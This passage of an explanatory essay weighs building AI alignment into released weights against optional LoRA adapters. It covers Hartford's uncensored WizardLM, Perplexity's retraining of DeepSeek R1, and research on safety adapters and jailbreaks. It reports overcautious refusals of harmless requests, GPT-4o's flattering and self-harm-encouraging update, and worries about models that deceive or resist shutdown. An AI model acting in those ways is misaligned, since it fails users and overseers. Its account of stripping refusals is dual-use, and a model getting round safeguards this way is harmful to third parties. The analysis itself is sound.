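# Should AI alignment live in the base model or in user-selectable adapters such as LoRA?

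## Base models, safety training and LoRA adapters

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Alignment means getting the model to behave as people want, from answering politely to refusing to help with a crime. Developers normally do this before they release the model. Some then publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who downloads them can run and change the model.

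A developer can therefore train safety behaviour into the weights it publishes, or publish a less restricted model and supply the safety behaviour as a small add-on file that users attach, swap or leave off. Such files usually use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The software developer Eric Hartford argued for something like the second option in 2023 under the name "composable alignment".

### How developers make a model

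Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The resulting pretrained model makes a poor assistant. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that such a model treats an instruction as text to continue, so a request for a recipe may produce several more requests for recipes.

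Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account of the process. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it reports about 47 days of pretraining and related stages and about 9 days of post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings. In one published version of the post-training data, only 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations, or about 7%, concern safety.

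### Two meanings of "base model"

Researchers usually mean the pretrained model when they write "base model". In discussions of releases, the same words often mean whatever the developer put up for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both senses in a single table: pretraining "produces a 'base model'", and releasing a model means "making the base model accessible to others". (LoRA users muddy things further, because for them the base is whichever model the adapter attaches to.)

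A model's pretrained and post-trained versions can be quite different, and developers don't always release both. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no released pretrained version, so anyone who downloads it gets the post-trained one. By contrast, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists models from the OLMo and Apertus projects whose developers published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every stage of post-training.

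A person who wants alignment kept out of the "base model" could be asking developers to publish the pretrained model alongside the aligned one, which many already do. They could also be making a much bigger request, that developers stop building safety behaviour into any of the weights they publish.

Pretrained models refuse some harmful requests even before they are trained for chat. The 2024 post *base llms refuse too* tested three small pretrained models and found that they refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The 48% figure is rough because the test looked for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and in some cases the model was only saying that it lacked the ability to help. Commenters also doubted that all three were pure text predictors, since developers filter unsafe material out of pretraining text and sometimes mix instructions into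 it. The Olmo 3 team openly includes instructions in a late stage of pretraining.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a controlled experiment. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text said about AI systems, then tested them on thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary pretrained model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, roughly 1% of the text, reduced the rate to 9%. Part of the gap remained after both models received identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose the misaligned option 34% and 9% of the time, respectively. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to large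 models in real use. Still, it shows that a base model's alignment is a matter of degree, and that whoever selects the pretraining text shapes the model's conduct, intentionally or not.

### What a LoRA adapter contains

A model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every entry in every table. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original tables and trained a compact correction to them instead:

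W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and the two add entry by entry. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and the trainer sets it far below d and k. The constant α controls the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune when the rank changes. W′ is the matrix the adapted model uses. Training starts with B at zero, so a new adapter has no effect.

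A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, the LoRA matrices A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 parameters each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the original.

The saving can be far larger, because the trainer need not adapt every matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix at rank 4, which cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions then need about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Swapping alignment in and out would be impractical without such small files. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters on one shared model, and reports that people had by then made hundreds of thousands of adapters for language and image models.

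### Merging and extraction

The corrected matrix W′ is the same size as W, so a developer can merge the adapter into the model by computing W′ once, saving it and discarding the adapter file. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) notes that merging leaves a single checkpoint with the same dimensions as the original. Someone can undo the merge by subtracting BA, with the same scaling, but only if they still have the adapter.

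The changes made by full fine-tuning can also be converted, approximately, into an adapter. *PHLoRA* (Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025) subtracted a model's original weights from its fully fine-tuned weights and compressed the difference into an adapter using singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the closest approximation of any chosen rank. This required no training data or further training. On Amazon's Nova models, adapters of rank 32 and 64 retained only about 35% to 52% of the change, measured by the squares of its singular values, but performed about as well as the fully fine-tuned models. On one question-answering test, the smallest model scored 83.5% with a rank-32 adapter and 85.0% with full fine-tuning.

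Those tests measured task skills, not refusals. Some evidence suggests that safety behaviour compresses too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that full safety fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model produced changes with an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, while a rank-1 adapter achieved comparable safety. They caution that LoRA's advantage depends on starting from a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering.

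Extracting alignment as an adapter requires both the pretrained and the aligned checkpoints. A developer who publishes both has, in effect, published the alignment as a detachable part. Users can run the pretrained model, or turn the difference between the two into an adapter, although that difference would contain the ability to follow instructions as well as the safety behaviour.

The file format therefore matters very little. Even safeguards that researchers class as part of the weights may begin as adapters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used one such method, circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters at several layers to scramble the model's processing of harmful material. It matters more which checkpoints the developer publishes and whether the safety behaviour is on by default. Defaults are important because many users will have neither the skill nor the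 incentive to remove a safeguard. The stage of training at which the model acquired the behaviour also matters, and so does who controls the computer running the model.

### Four places for a safeguard

Alignment can begin in the pretraining data. Developers can remove documents on dangerous subjects so that the model never learns them, or add documents that encourage good conduct. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular passages of safety reflection, and in the better of two variants, the success rate of attacks on the pretrained model fell from 9.9% to 1.0% on one test. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues review the evidence on removal in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and conclude that filtering out whole scientific domains can give durable protection, but filtering aimed at toxicity or refusal does not.

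Ordinary safety training changes the released weights, so its safeguards are included in every copy and are on by default. They are fragile, however, because further training can remove them, sometimes by accident.

A separate safety adapter works only if it is loaded, so users of an open-weight model can avoid it without any attack by not loading the file. In that respect it resembles a filter outside the model that screens requests and answers. Casper and colleagues think such filters are well worth releasing with open-weight models, but say they are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

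All of this changes when a company runs the model on its own servers. Users then send and receive text, and the company decides whether an adapter or filter stays on. The company can also give users some control without releasing the weights. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its interface, and a host could offer a menu of alignment adapters and refuse to run the model without one. An argument for user choice is therefore not automatically an argument for open weights.

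### Why nobody can recall open weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot roll back those copies, because a downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, who cannot delete it, monitor its use or replace it.

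Platforms such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that corrections are also limited, because they work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. The same is true of a safety adapter that a developer publishes after releasing the model.

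Because released weights can't be recalled, a hospital or researcher who has built on an open-weight model won't lose it if the developer changes its mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also credits open weights with distributing power and reducing single points of failure. But permanence gives developers a reason to publish only the aligned model at first, since they can release a less restricted one later but can't withdraw it once it is out. The easier it is to strip the alignment out of the first release, the less this option to wait is worth.

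### Three things people call alignment

So far, "safety behaviour" has referred to several things, and the case for letting users choose is stronger for some of them than for others.

The most familiar safety behavior is refusing misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. This mostly protects third parties, who have no say in which adapter the user loads. But there are good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with every request. Evaluators need these models to measure dangerous capabilities, because ordinary models often refuse the questions.

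How a model handles contested questions of value, such as abortion, religion or whether a joke is in bad taste, depends partly on preference data. People rate answers and the developer trains the model towards the ratings, so particular people's tastes end up in the weights. On these questions users have a strong claim to choose, since they have to live with the answers.

Alignment also covers the model's own honesty and restraint, including whether it deceives the person it works for, resists shutdown or acquires resources that nobody granted it. Few users would knowingly switch these traits off, and they matter more as models act on people's behalf. Training against misuse doesn't necessarily produce them. Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents targeted deception and power-seeking, but the safety examples in the standard post-training that followed dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous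 requests. Their best model made slightly more misaligned choices after post-training than before it, which they attributed to this mismatch.

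## The 2023 proposal to publish unaligned models and add alignment separately

On 22 May 2023, Eric Hartford uploaded *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, a retrained 30-billion-parameter version of the open chat model WizardLM, to Hugging Face (Cognitive Computations, 2023, upload history). He wrote on the model card that he wanted a WizardLM with no alignment built in, so that alignment "(of any sort) can be added separately", for example with an "RLHF LoRA" (now at QuixiAI, *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*).

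In the blog post *Uncensored Models*, Hartford says the makers of WizardLM and similar models started from a pretrained model such as Meta's LLaMA and trained it on questions and answers from ChatGPT. ChatGPT sometimes refused or moralised, so the new models learned to refuse too. In one of his examples, a user playing a spy asks for help hiding the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations, and the answer in the training data is a refusal to assist with espionage. Hartford removed as many refusals and "biased answers" as he could find and otherwise repeated the original training. He estimated the training time for the 7-billion-parameter version at about 26 hours on a rented machine.

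The resulting model followed instructions and held conversations, and it had still learned most of this from ChatGPT. "Unaligned" here means post-trained without the refusals, rather than only pretrained. A reader of the post asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer, and whether he would just be adding his own bias in another direction. The question is fair because political slant lacks the kind of stock wording that refusals tend to use and a filter can catch.

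RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to raise this quantity:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model at the start of that training. KL measures how much the two models differ in the answers they tend to give, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. For an RLHF LoRA, π₀ is the model with the adapter switched off.

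A church or a political party could in principle collect its own comparisons and train its own adapter on top of Hartford's model. Collecting the comparisons would be most of the work, because it requires finding suitable people and getting them to judge many answers.

### What Hartford conceded

Hartford called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular, public-facing chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he noted that alignment protects the company running the service from political, legal and public-relations trouble. He also wanted uncensored models to exist, for four reasons: people belong to different cultures, refusals block legitimate uses, owners should control their own computers, and nobody can build an alignment on top of a model that already has one.

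The concession makes the proposal more moderate than its reputation, but it relies heavily on whoever runs the service. If the published weights contain no safety behaviour, every company that builds a public chatbot on them has to add some and check that it works. A careless company will give the public the unaligned model, which Hartford himself thought was a bad idea.

### Ownership and other people

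"It's my computer, it should do what I want," Hartford wrote. He compared the model to his toaster and car, which do what he wants, and saw no reason for a model on his own machine to argue with him. The model card adds a gun to the comparison and states that users are responsible for whatever they do with the model.

The argument for letting users decide is hard to fault when a refusal protects only the user. It is much weaker when other people could get hurt. The proposal compares models to cars, but car owners need licences and insurance because other people use the road. Holding users responsible also works only if somebody can find them afterwards, which is harder when nobody can monitor a downloaded model.

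Unlike a knife, a model can supply knowledge that the user lacks, answer follow-up questions and write code. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium, worries most about encouragement. Some models without refusals respond enthusiastically to a bomb plan, which could push an isolated person closer to carrying it out. Philipp Weidmann, who develops software for stripping refusals from open-weight models, prefers to compare a model to a search engine. That comparison is closer, and a model does add little risk if it only repeats what an ordinary search would find. But that has to be shown for each subject, and the argument gets weaker as models become more capable than search.

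Hartford wanted developers to publish unaligned models. Owning a computer may well give someone the right to alter their copy of a model, but it doesn't oblige a developer to publish an unaligned one. Hartford also went beyond changing his own machine by publishing the altered model for everyone.

### Whose values

Hartford observed that ChatGPT's alignment generally followed American popular culture and law and, in his view, liberal and progressive politics. He objected to one company's outlook spreading to everyone else's models. He wrote that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model," and named Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims.

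This argument is persuasive on contested questions, but people also use it to defend models that will help with anything. A distinction from research on Chinese models shows where the argument stops applying. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, use "global censorship" for refusals that the major models share, such as refusing to give instructions for weapons, cyberattacks or the sexual abuse of children. They use "local censorship" for refusals that reflect one developer's policies or ideology. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, mapped what several models refuse to discuss and similarly found that the models behaved alike on illegal activities but very differently on politics.

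None of the groups on Hartford's list counts help with bomb-making among its values. A Muslim and a Republican may want different answers about alcohol or taxation, and each could have a model that gives those answers while both models refuse to explain how to poison a reservoir. Differences in values are therefore a good reason to let people choose how a model handles such topics, but they give almost no support to letting people choose whether it helps with weapons.

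Agreement among models may be poor evidence of agreement among people. To screen out shared refusals, Naseh and colleagues used three models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, both American companies. According to Hartford, open models also learned their refusals from ChatGPT, so a refusal that looks universal may be one company's decision copied many times. Harm to third parties is therefore a better dividing line than consensus. It rules out user choice on weapons whatever the companies agree on, but allows it where the risk falls mainly on the user. Rager and colleagues, for instance, found that a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused requests about drug use that Llama and Claude Haiku answered, and that Llama refused medical advice that Claude Haiku gave.

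A group's choice of alignment can affect other people, since a model tuned to one faction's taste can write thousands of pages of propaganda. Still, Hartford's argument, taken literally, calls for many alignments rather than none. Someone who wants a Christian model, for example, wants an aligned model. The unaligned model matters only as a starting point, so the case for pluralism depends on his argument about composability.

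### Legitimate requests that models refuse

Hartford gave three examples of uses that refusals block: novelists writing villains who do terrible things, adults lawfully seeking erotic roleplay, and people wondering how bombs work without intending to build one. A model can write a convincing murder without giving usable instructions. The bomb example is different because a curious person and a bomber may type exactly the same question, so the harm from answering depends on everyone who asks it.

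Refusals of harmless requests are nonetheless a real problem, and NPR notes that users of the big commercial chatbots complain about them. Some of the clearest measurements come from political questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* (2025), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes a test in which the AI search company Perplexity gave several models 1,000 prompts on topics censored in China. The article reports that about 5% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% from o3-mini and 0% from GPT-4o were rated as censored.

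In a more demanding comparison, Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 questions that none of their three screening models flagged as harmful but that DeepSeek's R1 model would not answer properly. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, censored 1,344 of them, or 13.4%. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 when the team ran it on their own machines. Because the team chose questions that R1 had failed to answer properly, the figures don't measure how often any model refuses ordinary users. They show that the rate for the same harmless questions can differ greatly between developers, even within one country.

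Measured censorship rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Perplexity put V3's rate at roughly 73%, more than five times what Naseh and colleagues found with their questions. When Naseh and colleagues tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. They concluded that many of those prompts were harmful requests with a Chinese setting. A high refusal rate on a "censorship" test can therefore mean that the model is refusing harmful requests.

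A developer can also train refusals that have little to do with harm or politics. Tulu 3, an open model with published safety data, learned to refuse or hold back on 36 topics. In Rager and colleagues' count, 20 of the 36 fall under headings such as incomplete requests, requests that the system can't fulfil, and questions that treat the assistant as a person. Deleting every refusal from data like this will remove some honest admissions of what the model can't do. Hartford's complaint is at least as good an argument for better-targeted refusals as for having none, and a model's answers to political test questions are very weak evidence of whether it will help a novelist write a chapter.

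### Weidmann on concentrated power

Weidmann has made a more political version of Hartford's point about culture. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities", the companies that make proprietary models, decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He added that if the powerful have unrestricted models and nobody else does, this "will lock in power structures forever".

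He is right about the asymmetry. Developers already train helpful-only models for their own evaluations, so companies have unrestricted versions regardless of what they release to the public. Hosting gives companies further control. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B answered nearly everything when they ran it themselves but was much stricter on its official website. Only people with the weights could avoid those extra restrictions.

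The best reply accepts all this but denies that publishing unrestricted models fixes it. Even if everyone has the same model, a large company or a government can do more with it because it has more chips and staff. It usually has a newer model too; NPR, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. Publication makes more difference to a lone attacker, and having the same model would not protect the intended victim of a bomb. NPR's examples are anecdotal but count against publication: a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, and a forum user wanted help with scam calls.

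Weidmann's argument is stronger in cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find and repair the same holes an attacker would look for. Law enforcement and security researchers also have uses for unrestricted models. But his complaint is mainly about who sets the limits, and removing them is only one possible response. Companies could let outsiders help set the rules, or let users choose on contested questions, while still refusing to help with mass violence.

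### R1 1776

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It avoided subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, even when people ran it on their own machines. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* explains that Chinese law requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values". This was also alignment, in the sense that a developer had trained a model to follow rules about acceptable answers, and many users outside China wanted that training undone.

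Perplexity tried to remove the Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1. Experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company retrained R1 on factual answers to 40,000 questions about them. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, and published the weights under a permissive licence. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges, and it did not disclose exactly where it got them.

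Perplexity claims on the *R1 1776* model card that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" with no loss of reasoning ability. In a test of 1,000 prompts, human and AI judges rated all of R1 1776's answers as uncensored, while the original R1 censored about 85%. Scores on language and mathematics tests hardly changed. The largest reported drop was from 80.96% to 79.8%, on a set of competition mathematics problems.

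Independent tests confirmed part of this. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers, but its answers seemed less accurate than the original R1's. For 600 of the questions, they had two OpenAI models choose the more factual of two answers, one from R1 1776 and one from the original R1 after the researchers had got it to respond. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer in 58.2% of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the Charter 08 manifesto, and GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false.

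Both judges came from OpenAI, as did the model that the team used as its standard of neutrality, so the comparison partly measures how closely an answer resembles what OpenAI's models would have written. That is a problem in a dispute about whose values go into a model. The mistakes about Qin don't depend on anyone's politics, though, and they suggest that Perplexity taught the model to speak freely about subjects on which its facts were unreliable.

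Rager and colleagues found that, at its normal numerical precision, the 70-billion-parameter version discussed Chinese political topics without refusing. But an 8-bit version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, refused 10 groups of topics that the full-precision model answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the compressed version and had censored more than the model the company tested. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship through the same service, perhaps because they tested after the fix or used the larger model.

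Language also made a difference. China Media Project (2025), a non-profit research group, tried the free version and got more nuanced answers in English, but found the Chinese answers largely unchanged. Asked in Chinese about Taiwan, the model still called it an inalienable part of China since ancient times. A later article from China Media Project (2025) reports much the same for other "uncensored" versions of R1 that developers had uploaded. Data from Naseh and colleagues help explain why. Of the censored answers they collected from R1, 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China and only 2.7% were outright refusals, and teaching a model to stop refusing does not change the stock statements.

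Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, may remove more censorship. Naseh and colleagues tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found censorship on at most 0.3% of their questions. In July 2026 Semafor reported that the AI company CTGT had distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not inherit the original's censorship. CTGT sells distilled models and tested only one pairing of models, with 152 pairs of prompts, so its result is encouraging but not conclusive.

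R1 1776 is the best example yet of the case for removable alignment. A government imposed its rules on a model, the developer published the weights, and a company abroad undid most of the effect for everyone who downloaded the new version. A technique that resists changes to the weights works whether or not the behaviour it protects is good, so making alignment permanent could preserve state censorship as well as refusals to help with weapons. The Semafor reporter was also right to draw the opposite lesson from the CTGT study, that if censorship is this easy to remove, other guardrails will be too.

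The case also shows that users have limited ability to choose for themselves. Naseh and colleagues note that retraining a model of this size takes far more computing power than an academic group has. Most people could therefore choose only between DeepSeek's version and Perplexity's, whose answers came from sources that Perplexity did not disclose. Perplexity gave users another option, but they still depended on a company to make it.

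### Does composability need an unaligned start?

Hartford argued that to compose an alignment, "one must start with an unaligned instruct model". Strictly, composability needs only weights that people can adjust. The arithmetic of an adapter is the same whether the matrix W it corrects comes from an aligned model or an unaligned one. Perplexity started from a heavily aligned model and changed its behaviour on the topics the company cared about.

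Hartford could answer that R1 1776 proves his point, because the old alignment reappeared when engineers compressed the model and was never really removed from its answers in Chinese. Someone who builds on an unaligned model has no earlier alignment to remove. This is a practical advantage, but it's a matter of degree, since training text shapes even an unaligned model. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that examined the influence of Chinese state media on CulturaX, a public collection of training text. The evidence suggests that Chinese information controls may affect models built elsewhere, though it doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. Training a model without refusals would not remove that influence.

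Composability also suggests that parts fit together without disturbing each other, and the evidence supports Hartford less well on this point. Naseh and colleagues deliberately trained a model to censor by mixing 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 ordinary training examples. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests held up. Changing a model's stance on one subject can therefore take very few examples, which helps anyone who wants to build a custom alignment, including governments. But the model also began to censor other Chinese topics that the added examples hadn't covered.

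The team used ordinary fine-tuning, not stacked adapters, but adapters are not guaranteed to avoid the same result. Loading two adapters changes the base weights W to W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Their effects on behaviour may not add the way the matrices do, because each adapter's effect depends on everything else in the model. A user who loads one adapter for religious sensibilities and another against fraud would have to test the pair together. Researchers have since built and tested adapters for safety, so experiments can show whether combined adapters behave as intended.

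### Whether anyone built the adapters

Hartford's plan implied a shared stock of alignments that people could browse and attach. The Hugging Face page for Perplexity's R1 1776 provides limited evidence of how far this happened. A copy of the page from November 2025 shows 57,030 downloads in the previous month and lists 11 fine-tuned versions, 12 compressed versions and one adapter, whose purpose isn't given in the listing. One model isn't enough to establish whether a stock of alignment adapters exists somewhere, but people sought out this model because of its values, and adapters should have been especially attractive because a full copy takes up about 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Perplexity itself published its alternative to DeepSeek's alignment as a complete set of weights.

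NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with their refusals edited out, compared with about 600 in 2024. These models may be popular partly because one modified model suits everyone who wants the refusals gone, whatever their politics or religion. A Christian or Muslim adapter, by contrast, needs a group of people who agree on what they want, are willing to judge answers, and prefer the result to the model's original alignment.

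## Safety adapters built and tested in research

Researchers have since trained safety adapters much like the ones Hartford imagined, and a model with one attached refuses most harmful requests. Some of these researchers also claim that an adapter can be better than ordinary safety training because it does less damage to the model's other abilities.

### The safety tax

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics, programming and conversation. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, a phenomenon that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. For reasoning models the usual name is "safety tax", and *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as a difference:

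tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

J measures how well the model reasons, θ₀ is its weights before safety training, and θ is its weights afterwards. If the model's reasoning stays level or improves, the tax is zero.

In *Safety Tax*, the source of the term, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The share of test questions that drew a harmful answer fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on a second set of examples, in which the model thinks at length before it refuses, lowered the average score by only about 7 points, but 30.8% of the questions still drew harmful answers.

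A careful developer would probably see a smaller loss, because Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples, whereas developers such as the Olmo 3 team mix them with far more general data. Part of the measured loss also comes from refusals rather than lost ability. In the first set of examples, the model always has the same short thought, that it should not answer, and then refuses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that models trained this way often refuse ordinary programming questions too.

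When users can remove a safety adapter, it matters a great deal how much the adapter reduces the model's other abilities. If it makes the model noticeably worse at mathematics, even people with no harmful intent have a good reason to leave it off.

### Why a small change might do less damage

Full fine-tuning on a set of refusals does nothing to preserve the model's mathematical ability. A low-rank adapter can change the model's weights in only a few directions, so if refusal needs only a few, the adapter should be able to add that behavior while leaving most of the model unchanged.

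Xue and Mirzasoleiman worked this out for a simplified case, in which the model is a single matrix that has learned one task (think of reasoning) and must now learn another (safety). Full fine-tuning learns the second task perfectly and forgets the first. This is because the safety data contain a little noise in the directions that reasoning uses, and training gets rid of the noise by shrinking those weights to nothing. A LoRA adapter has a limited number of directions to spend, and it spends them on safety first. Any left over go into erasing reasoning, and the resulting error on the reasoning task is at most about

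C(r − s)/d

Here r is the adapter's rank, s is the rank that safety needs, d is the number of directions the reasoning ability is spread across, and C is the error of a model that has learned nothing. Suppose safety needs rank 1 and the adapter has rank 5. If reasoning is spread across 100 directions, the damage to reasoning is at most about 4% of C. If it is spread across four, the formula guarantees no protection. The simplified case also assumes that safety and reasoning use separate directions, which is much of what needs explaining.

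They then tested the idea on reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using Huang and colleagues' refusal examples. To measure safety, they asked each model 310 harmful questions and had another model judge the answers. The best adapter versions of the 7-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat the original on competition mathematics and two programming tests, and did slightly worse on science questions. Their safety scores were about 0.03 below those of the fully trained models on a 0-to-1 scale. The adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model matched full training on safety but caused a small, persistent loss in reasoning. The comparison slightly favors the adapters because the team saved ten versions of each adapter and only five of each fully trained model.

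### Adapters against full training

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, ran a broader comparison on ordinary chat models. Their safety data were 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. They compared training all the weights on the safety data alone, training all the weights on the safety data mixed with 12,000 general examples, and training a LoRA adapter on the safety data alone. The table gives results for two of their three models. Lower is better for jailbreaks, and higher is better for everything else.

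| Model and training | Jailbreaks that succeed (WildJailbreak) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 40.05% | 70.43% | 71.2% | 7.65 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.22% | 60.4% | 6.64 |
| All weights, mixed data | 16.25% | 68.84% | 61.4% | 6.80 |
| LoRA adapter, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.47% | 70.2% | 7.64 |
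| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 18.30% | 54.48% | 45.8% | 7.43 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.34% | 32.6% | 6.06 |
| All weights, mixed data | 15.30% | 63.41% | 42.0% | 7.10 |
| LoRA adapter, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.49% | 45.6% | 7.31 |

The adapter stopped most of the jailbreaks on both models with very little loss in performance. On the third model, Mistral-7B, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 56.7% to 7.15% but lowered the general knowledge score by about 3.5 points.

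The fully trained Llama scored 9.34% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, probably because it had stopped answering rather than because it had lost facts. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. This explanation fits the outputs Mou and colleagues read, which included frequent refusals of harmless requests.

Using LoRA is not enough to ensure safety, because the training method matters as well as the size of the change. When the team instead trained adapters on pairs of better and worse answers, 29.4% of jailbreaks still worked on Qwen and 40% on Mistral.

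Mou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the adapters affect other abilities so little. A weight matrix responds strongly to inputs that point in some directions and weakly to others. If the adapter responds only to the weak directions, it will add little to the processing of ordinary text. They compared the eight main directions of each original matrix with the eight main directions of the change made by training, on a scale where 0 means the directions are at right angles. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for the adapters and above 0.4 for full training. The low figure is informative only in contrast with the higher one, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to right angles. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried to force their adapters further away from the original directions and got only modest, inconsistent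 gains.

An adapter could also make maintenance easier. Mou and colleagues divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and added them one group at a time, as a developer might after each round of testing. The success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%, while its general knowledge score fell by less than one point. The attacks came from a fixed list, but real attackers would invent new ones in response to each patch.

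### Results that disagree

Low-rank training doesn't always avoid the tax. *CLEAR* (2026) compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model of about the size Mou and colleagues used. An ordinary adapter lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 75.1% to 66.7%, almost as much as full fine-tuning, which lowered it to 66.3%.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman base their caution about models that don't reason on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model on which the adapter no longer offered a good tradeoff between safety and usefulness. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning, spread across fewer directions and therefore easier to damage. If that is right, adapters should also cause problems in the chat models on which Mou and colleagues succeeded. The difference could be due to model size, the training examples or the choice of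 matrices to adapt, and nobody has run an experiment to separate these. The adapters with the best results were also on models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek's R1.

### Using the adapter only when a prompt looks dangerous

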